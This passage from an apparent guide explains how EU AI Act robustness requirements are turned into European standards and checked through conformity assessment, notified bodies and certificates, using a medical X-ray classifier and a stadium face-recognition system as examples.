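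A European standard could still refer to ISO/IEC 24029 for measurement methods and add its own rules on thresholds, sample sizes and protective measures.

### Why the Commission asked for new standards

The Commission issued its first standardisation request for AI in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that matches the adopted text. The request covers ten subjects, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity listed separately, although the Act deals with them in a single article. According to the Commission's text, the resulting standards can support a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15.

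The European Commission says that European standards should rely on international ones where possible. It considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, could meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It ruled the standard unsuitable because the standard and the Act have different objectives and fundamentally different concepts of risk.

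The Joint Research Centre (JRC) has raised the same objection to international AI standards in general. Many address risks to an organisation's own goals, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. They also tend to cover how an organisation manages AI, whereas the Act regulates individual products. Many offer options or general guidance, but the Act needs requirements that an assessor can check.

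These objections do not apply equally to robustness. A test of whether a network's label changes when an X-ray is rotated by 3 degrees gives the same result regardless of whose risk it is meant to reduce, so the methods in ISO/IEC 24029 could serve the Act as well as any other purpose. The objection about options is much stronger, because the series lets the organisation choose the perturbations and the threshold.

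According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the European committee, JTC 21, had already declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, citing the specific European context. The trustworthiness standard was to cover robustness. Writing it separately lets the committee follow the Act more closely, but a company that sells worldwide may have to satisfy two sets of standards.

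### The robustness standard that moved from Part 2 to Part 5

The committee first planned a single trustworthiness framework. StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, lists five of the Commission's subjects under that framework: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The committee then divided the framework into parts under the number EN 18229.

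Part 2 initially covered both accuracy and robustness. DIN lists that project as starting on 15 May 2025. The Serbian standards institute, ISS (2025), recorded the end of a comment period on 6 January 2026, at stage 20.60. International stage codes in the twenties mark the preparatory stage, when experts are still drafting. The public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and outsiders can comment, comes at stage 40.

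By July 2026, Part 2 had become a standard on transparency, and Portail Qualité listed no part on accuracy or robustness. According to DIN, both subjects returned on 4 August 2026, when work began on Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness. Each of the five subjects now has its own part.

The change of plan makes the drafts easy to confuse. DIN still lists prEN 18229-2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, but the summary below the title is about transparency. A manufacturer that ordered this draft to learn about robustness would probably receive the wrong document.

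For Part 5 itself, DIN's entry from August 2026 contains a start date and a project number, but no summary and no draft. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether the standard will cite ISO/IEC 24029, set any thresholds or require a minimum sample size. These are the relevant European documents and their latest known stages:

| Document | Subject | Main article of the Act | Latest known stage |
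|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | 17 | Published by July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft dated May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026 |
| EN 18229-4 (planned) | Accuracy | 15(1) and 15(3) | Work began 4 August 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 (planned) | Robustness | 15(1) and 15(4) | Work began 4 August 2026, no draft listed |

### Where deliberate attacks belong

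EN 18286 is the only one of these documents that has been published. Its enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), sets requirements for the organisation that provides an AI system. The draft has no normative references, which are other documents a user must apply to conform, so a company could follow it without using ISO/IEC 24029.

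The draft does usefully distinguish verification from validation. Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils specified requirements. Validation also establishes that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. If the X-ray manufacturer sets a maximum failure rate of 5% and measures 4%, it has verified the device. To validate the device, it would also have to show that 5% is acceptable when a wrong label could mean a missed collapsed lung. The draft's definition gives no method for showing this.

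CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) is more likely to contain that reasoning. Article 9 requires the manufacturer to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This analysis could show that missing a collapsed lung does more harm than a false alarm, which would justify a stricter threshold for missed cases. But it would not determine how the tester should rotate the images or how many to use.

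Deliberate attacks fall mainly under the cybersecurity standard, because Article 15 treats adversarial examples and data poisoning as threats to cybersecurity. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went to the national bodies in May 2026, and the catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as its expected publication date.

This division differs from the ISO/IEC series, where the Part 3 draft covers both natural changes and attacks. In the European system, an accidental 3-degree tilt would fall under the robustness standard, and the same tilt chosen by an attacker would fall under the cybersecurity standard. A manufacturer could run both tests on the same rotated images but would have to report the results under different standards. Both standards could also omit the search for the worst angle if each is written on the assumption that the other covers it. When the European Commission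 reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, the main problems it found included the relationship between the standards, their scope and the level of detail in their technical requirements.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, left the wording of Article 15 unchanged but added a cross-reference to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The rule does not cover robustness against errors and faults, and the X-ray manufacturer cannot use it because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

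### The new dates

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these dates, and postponed both:

| Systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
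| Annex I products, such as the X-ray device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The European Union attributed the delay partly to the late arrival of standards, common specifications and other guidance, and to the slow creation of national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so Article 15 will apply even if the robustness standard is not ready.

The schedule for Annex III systems is tight. EN 18286 took at most about nine months from enquiry to publication, and the cybersecurity standard took about eight, judging by its catalogue dates. At that pace, the enquiry on Part 5 would have to open by about March 2027 for the standard to be published before 2 December 2027, and the Commission would still need time to assess the text after that. The X-ray manufacturer's deadline is eight months after the December date. The committee may be able to shorten the drafting by reusing material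 from the old Part 2.

If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. It might also issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance can help a manufacturer interpret "appropriate", but neither guidance nor codes of practice gives that presumption.

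Two other provisions affect how much of Article 15 will apply to the X-ray device. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where existing product laws give equal or better protection. It may then limit the corresponding requirements of the AI Act, including those in Article 15, but only if the overall level of protection stays the same. How much of Article 15 applies to medical devices could therefore depend on whether the Commission considers their existing safety rules equivalent on robustness.

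Under the other provision, if the manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of the X-ray device before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, provided the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a new device in 2029 that never had to comply with Article 15, although the device would still have to comply with medical device law.

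### The dispute over faster drafting

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They also decided that a draft with a positive result in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote that normally follows. The aim was to have the standards available by the end of 2026. At least two of the standards needed for Article 15 will miss that target, because the cybersecurity standard is expected in January 2027 and work on Part 5 only began in August.

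CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. They pointed out that the working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry and the enquiry would remain open to everyone. However, if a standard skips the formal vote, the committee will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. Suppose a statistician notices during the enquiry that a robustness test lacks a minimum sample size. The first edition could still contain this flaw, and if the Commission accepted that edition, manufacturers could rely on it for the presumption of conformity.

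People were already arguing about who writes the standards when the faster procedure was introduced. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, had complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes. These questions matter more with a small drafting group, because fewer people choose the initial wording.

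The European Commission answered that more than half of the experts in JTC 21 were from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent experts, citing a questionnaire from the committee's own inclusiveness group. This is weak evidence, since the Commission also said it had no official statistics and could see only which national body had appointed each expert. It defended industry's strong role by saying that the work requires technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards.

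The two sides also disagree about public access. The EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that had legal effects. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the drafting should therefore be open too. The Commission holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal, and that the ruling therefore does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. If the Commission is right, a hospital could demand access to the robustness standard once it is cited, but not to the discussions in which the experts chose its thresholds.

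The dispute is still open. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to be more transparent about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The general rules may also change. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed a Commission proposal to replace the 2012 regulation under which the Commission requests harmonised standards and decides whether to cite them.

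## How the AI Act's conformity assessment works

Before selling a high-risk AI system, the company responsible for it (the "provider" in the AI Act) must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on robustness. This procedure is called conformity assessment. Depending on the system, either a notified body or the provider itself examines the evidence. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act that marks the July 2026 changes, gives the current rules.

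### Three routes

Article 43 sets out three procedures. A provider can find the right one by asking these questions in order:

1. Does the system fall under a product law in Section A of Annex I, such as the one on medical devices? If so, the provider follows that law's own procedure, and the AI Act's requirements become part of it. This applies even if Annex III also lists the system's use.
2. If not, is it a biometric system of a kind listed in Annex III? These systems identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or recognise emotions. A provider that has applied harmonised standards may choose between assessing the system itself and going to a notified body. Any other provider must go to a notified body.
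3. Does Annex III list another use, such as screening job applicants? If so, the provider assesses the system itself.

Self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control, consists of three checks under Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. The provider receives no certificate, and nobody outside the company has to read a recruitment program's robustness tests before the program goes on sale. The Commission may extend the notified-body procedure to such systems, but must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

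Products in Section B of Annex I, such as aircraft, follow none of these routes. In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the maker of an AI-controlled robot arm must now follow the Machinery Regulation instead. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation, consistent with the AI Act's level of protection, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to gain a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation too.

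### When standards replace the notified body

Suppose a company sells a system that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with photographs of banned fans. The company claims that poor light lowers the system's accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. If harmonised standards cover all the requirements and the company has followed them in full, it may carry out the assessment itself. If it has applied only part of a standard, it needs a notified body.

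The planned robustness standard may not be ready when the requirements start to apply to such systems in December 2027. The company would then probably need a notified body, even if it had followed every other standard. The Act requires a notified body where harmonised standards "do not exist" but does not specify whether one missing standard is enough. However, it would be odd to require an outside review when a company skips one clause of a robustness standard but not when there is no robustness standard to follow.

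The Commission can also cite a standard with a restriction. If it accepted all of a robustness standard except the clause on thresholds, the notified body would have to examine only that part.

Some product laws similarly let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Union clarified in 2026 that high-risk AI does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body, but a product assessed without one may still be high-risk. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the draft guidelines interpret the conformity assessment test broadly and cover more products than businesses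 may have assumed.

A provider that uses either exception also judges for itself whether it has applied the standards correctly. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 lets each provider choose its own threshold. If the robustness standard did the same, the stadium company could choose 2 points, justify the choice and pass its own assessment without anyone else reading the justification before the sale.

### From application to certificate

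Annex VII sets out the notified-body procedure. The stadium company may choose any notified body designated for its type of system. If the police were going to use the system, a market surveillance authority would act as the notified body instead. These authorities normally check products already on sale.

Another special rule applies when a company builds the system on its own general-purpose AI model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, is then responsible for the assessment, but the Commission must delegate the work to a notified body.

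The company applies to a notified body by submitting a description of its quality management system, a list of the AI systems covered and the technical documentation for each. It must declare in writing that it has not filed the same application with another body, so it cannot ask two at once and keep the more favourable answer. Notified bodies must also tell each other about certificates they have refused.

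In the quality management audit, the notified body checks whether the company's procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its systems meet the Act's requirements. For example, an auditor could confirm that the company always sets its thresholds before testing, but this would not show that a 2-point loss of accuracy is acceptable or that the system stays within that limit.

The notified body reads the robustness evidence in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires this file to include the metrics used to measure robustness, the main characteristics of the test data, the test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed. The company must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system. If it has not applied harmonised standards, it must describe how it met the Act's requirements and list any other standards it used, such as ISO/IEC 24029. Annex IV does not require a robustness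 proof, a minimum sample size or a confidence interval.

Where relevant, the notified body receives full access to the training, validation and test data, but only as far as its task requires. For instance, it could check whether photographs in the robustness test also appear in the training data, which would make the system seem more robust than it is.

The notified body may ask the company for more evidence or order it to run more tests. If the company measured the effect of poor light on only 200 faces, for example, the body could ask for a test on 5,000. If the company's tests do not satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate"; otherwise, it has no duty to repeat the company's tests.

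A notified body can demand the trained network and its weights only if it gives reasons, needs them to assess conformity, and has exhausted all other reasonable means. Testers can run ordinary statistical tests without the weights by submitting images and recording the answers. But formal verification tools need the weights, as do attacks that calculate gradients directly. So unless the company hands over the network voluntarily, a notified body will usually read a report about a robustness proof without being able to check the proof.

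If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". If it doesn't, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the system fails because of its training data, the company must retrain it before applying again.

**Surveillance.** After issuing the certificate, the notified body carries out periodic audits to check that the company still follows its approved procedures. It may test the system again during these audits. Annex VII does not specify how often they must take place.

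### What the certificate must state

The certificate must give the provider's name and address, the conclusions of the examination, any conditions for the certificate's validity, and the data needed to identify the system. The Act does not expressly require it to state the domain, the perturbations, the expected response or the threshold behind a robustness claim.

A more general rule could fill this gap. The certificate and its annexes must contain all information relevant to evaluating the system's conformity and, where applicable, to controlling it in use. A notified body could reasonably conclude that this includes the lighting conditions in the robustness test. Another might write only that the system meets Article 15 and refer to a confidential file. The stadium operator would learn much more from the first certificate, even if both systems were equally robust.

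The provider of a biometric system must also upload the instructions for use and a scanned copy of the certificate to an EU database. For systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the entry is in a non-public section and omits the certificate. Medical devices do not have to be in the database unless Annex III also lists their use, so a hospital may have to ask the manufacturer of an X-ray system for its certificate. The CE marking does show whether a notified body took part, because the body's identification number must then follow it.

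### The X-ray device

The X-ray device goes through the procedure in the EU's medical device law. MDCG (2025) explains how that law and the AI Act fit together. It is joint guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, which are both made up of member states' representatives. Medical device law divides devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. A notified body must assess every device in Class IIa or above, which according to the guidance includes most medical AI.

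The notified body examines the X-ray device under both the AI Act and medical device law. It has the same powers as in the stadium case to see the data, order or run tests and, as a last resort, examine the network. The 2026 amendment added Annex VII's rules on quality management and surveillance to the procedure, but not the paragraphs on what a certificate must state. The form of the device's certificate therefore depends on medical device law.

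A notified body can certify Class IIa and IIb devices without reading every technical file. It must review at least one representative device per category for Class IIa, or per narrower group of similar devices for Class IIb. MDCG confirms that these sampling rules also apply to high-risk AI. If the device with the 5-degree claim is one of a manufacturer's eight Class IIa devices in the same category, the body could review one of the other seven and issue the certificate without reading the evidence for that claim. MDCG's guidance is not legally binding and is older than the amendment, but the amended Act still refers manufacturers to the procedure in medical device law.

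A hospital that develops its own X-ray classifier and uses it only in-house may not need a notified body. If the hospital meets the conditions in medical device law, the MDCG does not consider the classifier high-risk, so Article 15 does not apply. A manufacturer that sells the same network could still need a certificate.

### Expiry, updates and continued learning

A certificate lasts at most four years for a system listed in Annex III, such as the stadium system, and five years for a product under Annex I, such as the X-ray device. After a reassessment, the notified body can extend it for further periods of the same length. If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time.

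An update can require a new assessment much sooner if it is a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after sale that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. If the X-ray manufacturer extends a device assessed only for adults to children, it changes the intended purpose. Changing the colour of a button would normally affect neither compliance nor the intended purpose.

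Retraining is harder to classify. It usually changes the network's weights, so the manufacturer would lose its proofs for all 200 X-rays even if the new network were more robust. But the device might still comply with Article 15, which does not require a proof. The manufacturer could run the verification again and find that all 200 claims still hold.

The stadium company must tell its notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. The AI Act's rules for products do not include this step, so the X-ray manufacturer reports changes under medical device law and must separately check whether they are substantial under the AI Act.

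For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act lets providers have changes assessed in advance. The provider describes the planned changes in the technical documentation and explains how it will keep the system compliant. For example, the X-ray manufacturer might plan to retrain the network every six months and install the new version only if tilting the X-rays of 3,000 new patients changes the network's label for fewer than 3% of them. If the notified body accepted this plan, versions that followed it would not need a new assessment. MDCG says that such changes should also not count as changes to the certified device under medical device law.

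This approach suits statistical tests better than proofs, because nobody can prove a property of weights that do not yet exist. The plan could still require a new proof before each release.

The explicit exemption covers only systems that continue to learn. A manufacturer that retrains its network in the laboratory could argue that a planned update also falls outside the general definition of a substantial modification, which excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment. The Commission's guidelines should settle such questions, but the AI Office was still preparing them in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

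Customers can also make substantial modifications. If a hospital retrains the X-ray device on its own patients' data and this affects compliance in a way the manufacturer had not planned for, the hospital legally becomes the provider and must carry out a new conformity assessment.

### Who may act as a notified body

A national notifying authority examines each body that applies. The body must be independent of the providers it assesses and of their competitors, and it may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It needs permanent access to enough staff who know the relevant types of AI, data and legal requirements. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object if the body holds an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relies on other evidence.

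A notified body may subcontract work if the provider agrees. A body without experts in formal verification could therefore ask a specialist laboratory to check a proof. The notified body would still be responsible for the result, and its own staff would have to know enough to evaluate the laboratory's work.

The 2026 amendment simplified designation for bodies that already assess products such as medical devices. A body can submit one application and go through one assessment for both the AI Act and the product law, if the product law offers such a procedure. A body that works under several product laws applies only once under the AI Act.

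The amendment also lets existing product bodies assess high-risk AI before they are designated under the AI Act, provided an authority has already checked their independence, integrity and relevant expertise under the product law. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

The amendment's introductory explanations describe the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would then end in January 2028, about six months before the requirements for medical devices start to apply on 2 August 2028. Article 43 itself sets only a deadline for applying, not an end date for the power. The more practical reading is that a body that applies in time can continue while the authority considers its application, but the Act does not say so. An X-ray manufacturer planning an assessment for mid-2028 therefore needs to know whether its notified body has applied and when it expects a decision.

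### What the designation codes cover

A designation does not cover every kind of AI. The new Annex XIV contains a list of codes that authorities must use to define what each body may assess:

| Codes | What they cover |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I |
| AIB 0201 to 0203 | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition |
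| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, and search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 | Machine learning on structured data |
| AIH 0202 | Machine learning on signals and audio |
| AIH 0203 | Machine learning on text |
| AIH 0204 | Machine learning on images and video |
| AIH 0205 | Machine learning systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
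| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

The AIP and AIB codes describe the product or use, and the AIH codes describe the technology. The X-ray device needs a body with AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0204, for images. The stadium system needs a body with AIB 0201 and AIH 0204. If the X-ray manufacturer added a language model that wrote a report on each image, the body would also need AIH 0301.

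A code shows that a national authority has found a body competent to assess a type of system, but not how the body tests robustness. Annex XIV names no test method, verification tool, sample size or threshold for any code. A hospital cannot tell from the code AIH 0204 whether a body employs specialists who can design an adaptive attack or mainly reviews manufacturers' test reports.

The gap matters more for newer technologies. For image classifiers, a notified body can at least choose among the methods in ISO/IEC 24029. The code AIH 0301 covers systems that write text, generate images or answer open questions, but does not specify what counts as a small change to a prompt or an acceptable change in the answer.

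Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can use other software, are difficult to classify. Many are based on general-purpose models, which places them under AIH 0301. AIH 0401 lists agentic AI but is meant for technologies that no other code covers. A body designated only for generative AI might consider itself competent to assess an agent that orders follow-up scans, while an authority might expect it to hold AIH 0401 as well. The Commission can add, remove or move codes as the technology changes.

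## What notified bodies and other certifiers examine in practice

A member state needs a notifying authority before it can designate notified bodies under the AI Act. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint one, along with a market surveillance authority. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had appointed both, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how countries implement the Act: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve others, including France, Germany and Spain, had a draft law, an announcement or just one of the two authorities. The remaining six, including Austria and Belgium, had neither authority.

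Germany's upper house cleared the national AI law in July 2026, according to *KI-MIG*, a press release from TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies. The draft law gave both roles to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications.

Appointing an authority is only the first step. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that designation procedures could not start until the EU and the member states had adopted further implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. On that estimate, no medical device body will be designated under the AI Act before 2027. That would leave about eighteen months to designate the bodies and assess all the devices. Team-NB expected bottlenecks near the deadline and said the late standards would make each assessment more complex.

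Team-NB has an interest in quick and simple designation, because its members earn income from assessments. But EU legislators also cited delays in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the requirements.

The July 2026 amendment eased the problem for the X-ray manufacturer by letting existing medical device bodies assess AI while they wait for designation. It does not help the company that sells face recognition to stadiums, because no product law covers its system and it therefore has no existing body to turn to. The company may need one in December 2027, when there may be few to choose from.

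### The questions notified bodies ask

Medical devices provide the best evidence of what an assessment involves, because notified bodies have examined AI in them for years under medical device law. Their shared checklist is Team-NB and IG-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024). IG-NB, the alliance of German notified bodies, published the first public version in 2020. The current 28-page version consists mainly of questions about how the manufacturer works, such as "Can the manufacturer reproduce the test and validation results?"

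The questionnaire explicitly sets requirements for processes, not products. Its use is voluntary, and it leaves out the AI Act's specific requirements. According to Team-NB (2024), a comprehensive revision will add them, but the association's website still offered the 2024 version in June 2026.

Many of the questions bear on robustness. These are the most relevant, with examples of what the X-ray manufacturer might submit:

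| Subject of the question | Possible evidence for the X-ray device |
|---|---|
| Inputs that do not meet the specification | A test showing that the device rejects an image tilted by 12 degrees |
| Patients or surroundings other than those specified | An analysis of what could happen if a hospital used the device on children |
| Boundaries of safe operation | Test results that show where the label starts to change |
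| Attacks on the AI | A list of threats and the measures taken against each |
| Differences between field data and training data | A plan to compare new patients' ages with those in the training data |
| Drift after sale | A failure rate at which the manufacturer will investigate |

The question on the boundaries of safe operation is the closest to a request for a robustness claim. The manufacturer is asked to explain how it determined them, and the suggested methods include analysing worst cases and inputs outside the accepted range. A manufacturer could answer with a domain, a set of perturbations, an expected response and a threshold, but the questionnaire does not rule out the answer that two radiologists considered 5 degrees a reasonable limit. For this question, it cites no law or standard that would help an auditor demand more.

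Another question concerns how far individual features would have to change before the model reached a different prediction, which is an open-ended question about stability. Team-NB and IG-NB ask only whether the manufacturer has considered evaluating this, and they aim the question mainly at tabular data, such as a list of blood test results. An auditor would have to extend it to images.

The questionnaire covers statistics more fully in some respects than the Part 3 draft of ISO/IEC 24029. It asks the manufacturer to justify the number of records, to report performance separately for different features, and to assess whether its confidence intervals remain valid for different inputs. If the manufacturer had tested 200 X-rays and found a 4% failure rate, an auditor would therefore have a reason to ask about the confidence interval around the 4%. But the questionnaire does not specify how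 narrow that interval should be, and it sets no minimum sample size, maximum failure rate or confidence level.

The questions about attacks cover data poisoning, adversarial examples and the extraction of training data or the model. Team-NB and IG-NB warn that these weaknesses are difficult or impossible to fix, and ask whether the manufacturer has hardened its algorithms. They do not ask which attack the manufacturer used to test the hardened algorithms, or whether that attack was designed with the defence in mind. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy these questions with a defence that an adaptive attack would defeat.

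The questionnaire cites ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring classifier performance, but no part of ISO/IEC 24029. A manufacturer can still submit evidence that follows the 24029 series, but auditors will have no shared instructions for interpreting it, so it would help for the manufacturer to explain what its tests or proofs cover.

Team-NB and IG-NB take their firmest position on devices that keep learning after sale. Notified bodies do not currently consider these devices "certifiable" unless the manufacturer ensures that they operate safely within the limits of the original validation. The AI Act may seem less strict, because it lets a manufacturer have planned changes assessed in advance. The two positions are compatible if the plan keeps each new version within limits that the notified body has already examined.

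### What evidence counts

For medical devices, the main evidence is clinical. According to the joint MDCG guidance on the two laws, the manufacturer must show through clinical evaluation that its device is safe and gives accurate, reliable and clinically relevant results. The AI Act also requires the manufacturer to validate robustness and cybersecurity, among other things. The manufacturer can keep all this in a single technical file and choose its own validation methods. Neither the guidance nor the questionnaire calls for a robustness proof.

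MDCG expects the data to represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition, and also mentions the device's operating environment and the measurements it will receive. One purpose is to find groups for which the model performs worse, including those for which its performance declines over time. Such data are good evidence about natural variation because the images come from real patients rather than from software that rotates existing images.

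A clinical study with excellent overall results can still provide little evidence about a particular perturbation. If 2% of patients lean by more than 3 degrees, a study of 3,000 patients contains only 60 such images. Even if the device labels all 60 correctly, its true error rate on leaning patients could be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. A separate test on rotated copies would provide some of the missing evidence, as long as the manufacturer states clearly in the file that the copies are artificial.

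Clinical evidence also says little about attacks, so the notified body has to rely on the manufacturer's security tests or arrange its own.

Both laws require the manufacturer to keep checking the device after sale. According to MDCG, the AI Act's main addition is the duty to look for interactions with other AI systems where relevant. For example, a hospital might install software that uses AI to sharpen X-rays before they reach the device. Every image would then differ slightly from those in the clinical study, even though the patients and the X-ray device had not changed. A test of tilt and noise before sale would probably miss this, but monitoring could catch it if the hospital told the manufacturer about the new software.

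The questionnaire asks for figures at this stage too. The monitoring plan should state the thresholds at which the manufacturer will act, a point the Part 3 draft leaves open. Team-NB and IG-NB also ask how often the manufacturer checks that its reference diagnoses are up to date. If radiologists changed their definition of a small collapsed lung, the device could become less accurate even though its labels stayed the same.

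### Testing the device or reading the file

Notified bodies mainly review the manufacturer's evidence. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes testing by the body as an additional step when the technical documentation does not clearly show that the device complies with the Act. The body can then run tests itself or commission them.

Team-NB also states that its members may examine source code if tests and audits are not enough, but the provision it cites, Article 74(13), gives that power to market surveillance authorities. A notified body's own power comes from Annex VII, which lets it examine the trained model as a last resort.

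The main practical obstacle is obtaining suitable test data. To measure accuracy independently, the notified body needs well-documented X-rays that have reliable diagnoses and that the manufacturer has not used. Team-NB calls the supply of such datasets a critical challenge and does not expect the EU's planned system for sharing health data to be ready in time. Medical images are personal data, so using the manufacturer's own data requires both sides to have secure systems and agreements that satisfy privacy law. Team-NB fears these requirements may prove too demanding in practice.

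These obstacles are smaller for the 5-degree claim, which the body can test without diagnoses. It could take images from a public collection, rotate them and run them through the device. Images from a hospital that had never worked with the manufacturer would be better, because the manufacturer may have trained the network on the public ones, which could make the device look more stable than it is. Even so, the body could run this check in days and would learn more from it than from reading more of the manufacturer's report.

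A body that relies on the manufacturer's tests can also repeat a sample of them. Suppose the manufacturer reports 30 failures in 3,000 tests but has hidden another 30, so that the failure rate looks like 1% instead of 2%. If the body repeats 50 randomly chosen tests, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one hidden failure. It would have to repeat about 285 to raise that chance to 95%. If the device labels an image in a second, the extra tests add only a few minutes of computing time, so most of the effort goes into setting up the first test.

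The equivalent check for a proof is to run a second verification tool, which requires the network's weights. The body could ask the manufacturer to run it while an auditor watches, so that the weights stay on the manufacturer's premises. The auditor would still need to confirm that the file being verified contains the same network as the device.

### Certificates for companies and their processes

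Private certification bodies audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation manages its AI. The certificate applies to the management system, not to a product. The company decides which of its activities the management system covers, and the certificate states that scope, so a buyer has to check whether the scope includes the product in question.

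A certificate for how a manufacturer manages its AI supports only a limited conclusion about robustness. An auditor may confirm that the manufacturer of a device that labels X-rays assesses the risks of its AI, assigns someone to deal with them and keeps records of its tests. The device's neural network could still change its label for 20% of X-rays when they are tilted, provided the manufacturer had followed its own procedures in deciding that this was acceptable. Two companies with identical certificates may therefore sell devices that differ greatly in robustness.

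The same limit applies to developers of the most capable models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. The certificate is evidence that an outside auditor has examined how the company manages AI, but it does not show how often Claude's answers change when a user rewords a question, or how well the model resists attempts to make it misbehave.

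LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, certifies the processes by which companies design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI. This certification is more relevant to robustness than a general management certificate, because the evaluation process includes choosing and running tests. An auditor could find, for instance, that a developer always tests on images it has not used for training. That would make the developer's test results more credible, but LNE would still be certifying the process rather than the results.

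| Certificate | What the certifier examines | What a buyer can conclude about robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device certificate | The manufacturer's quality management and some or all of its technical files | The evidence satisfied the body, if it read the file for this device |
| AI Act certificate for a biometric system | The provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation | The evidence for this system satisfied the body |
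| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The management system within the stated scope | The company has procedures for managing AI risks |
| LNE process certificate | How the company develops and evaluates AI | The company follows a defined process when it tests |

Process certificates have one advantage over product certificates, because a good testing process applies to every retrained version of a network, including future ones. The X-ray manufacturer's customers would benefit from both, but they can learn only from the product assessment whether anyone outside the company has looked at the 5-degree claim. EN 18286, the harmonised standard on quality management, has the same limitation as the other process standards.

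### The manufacturer as client

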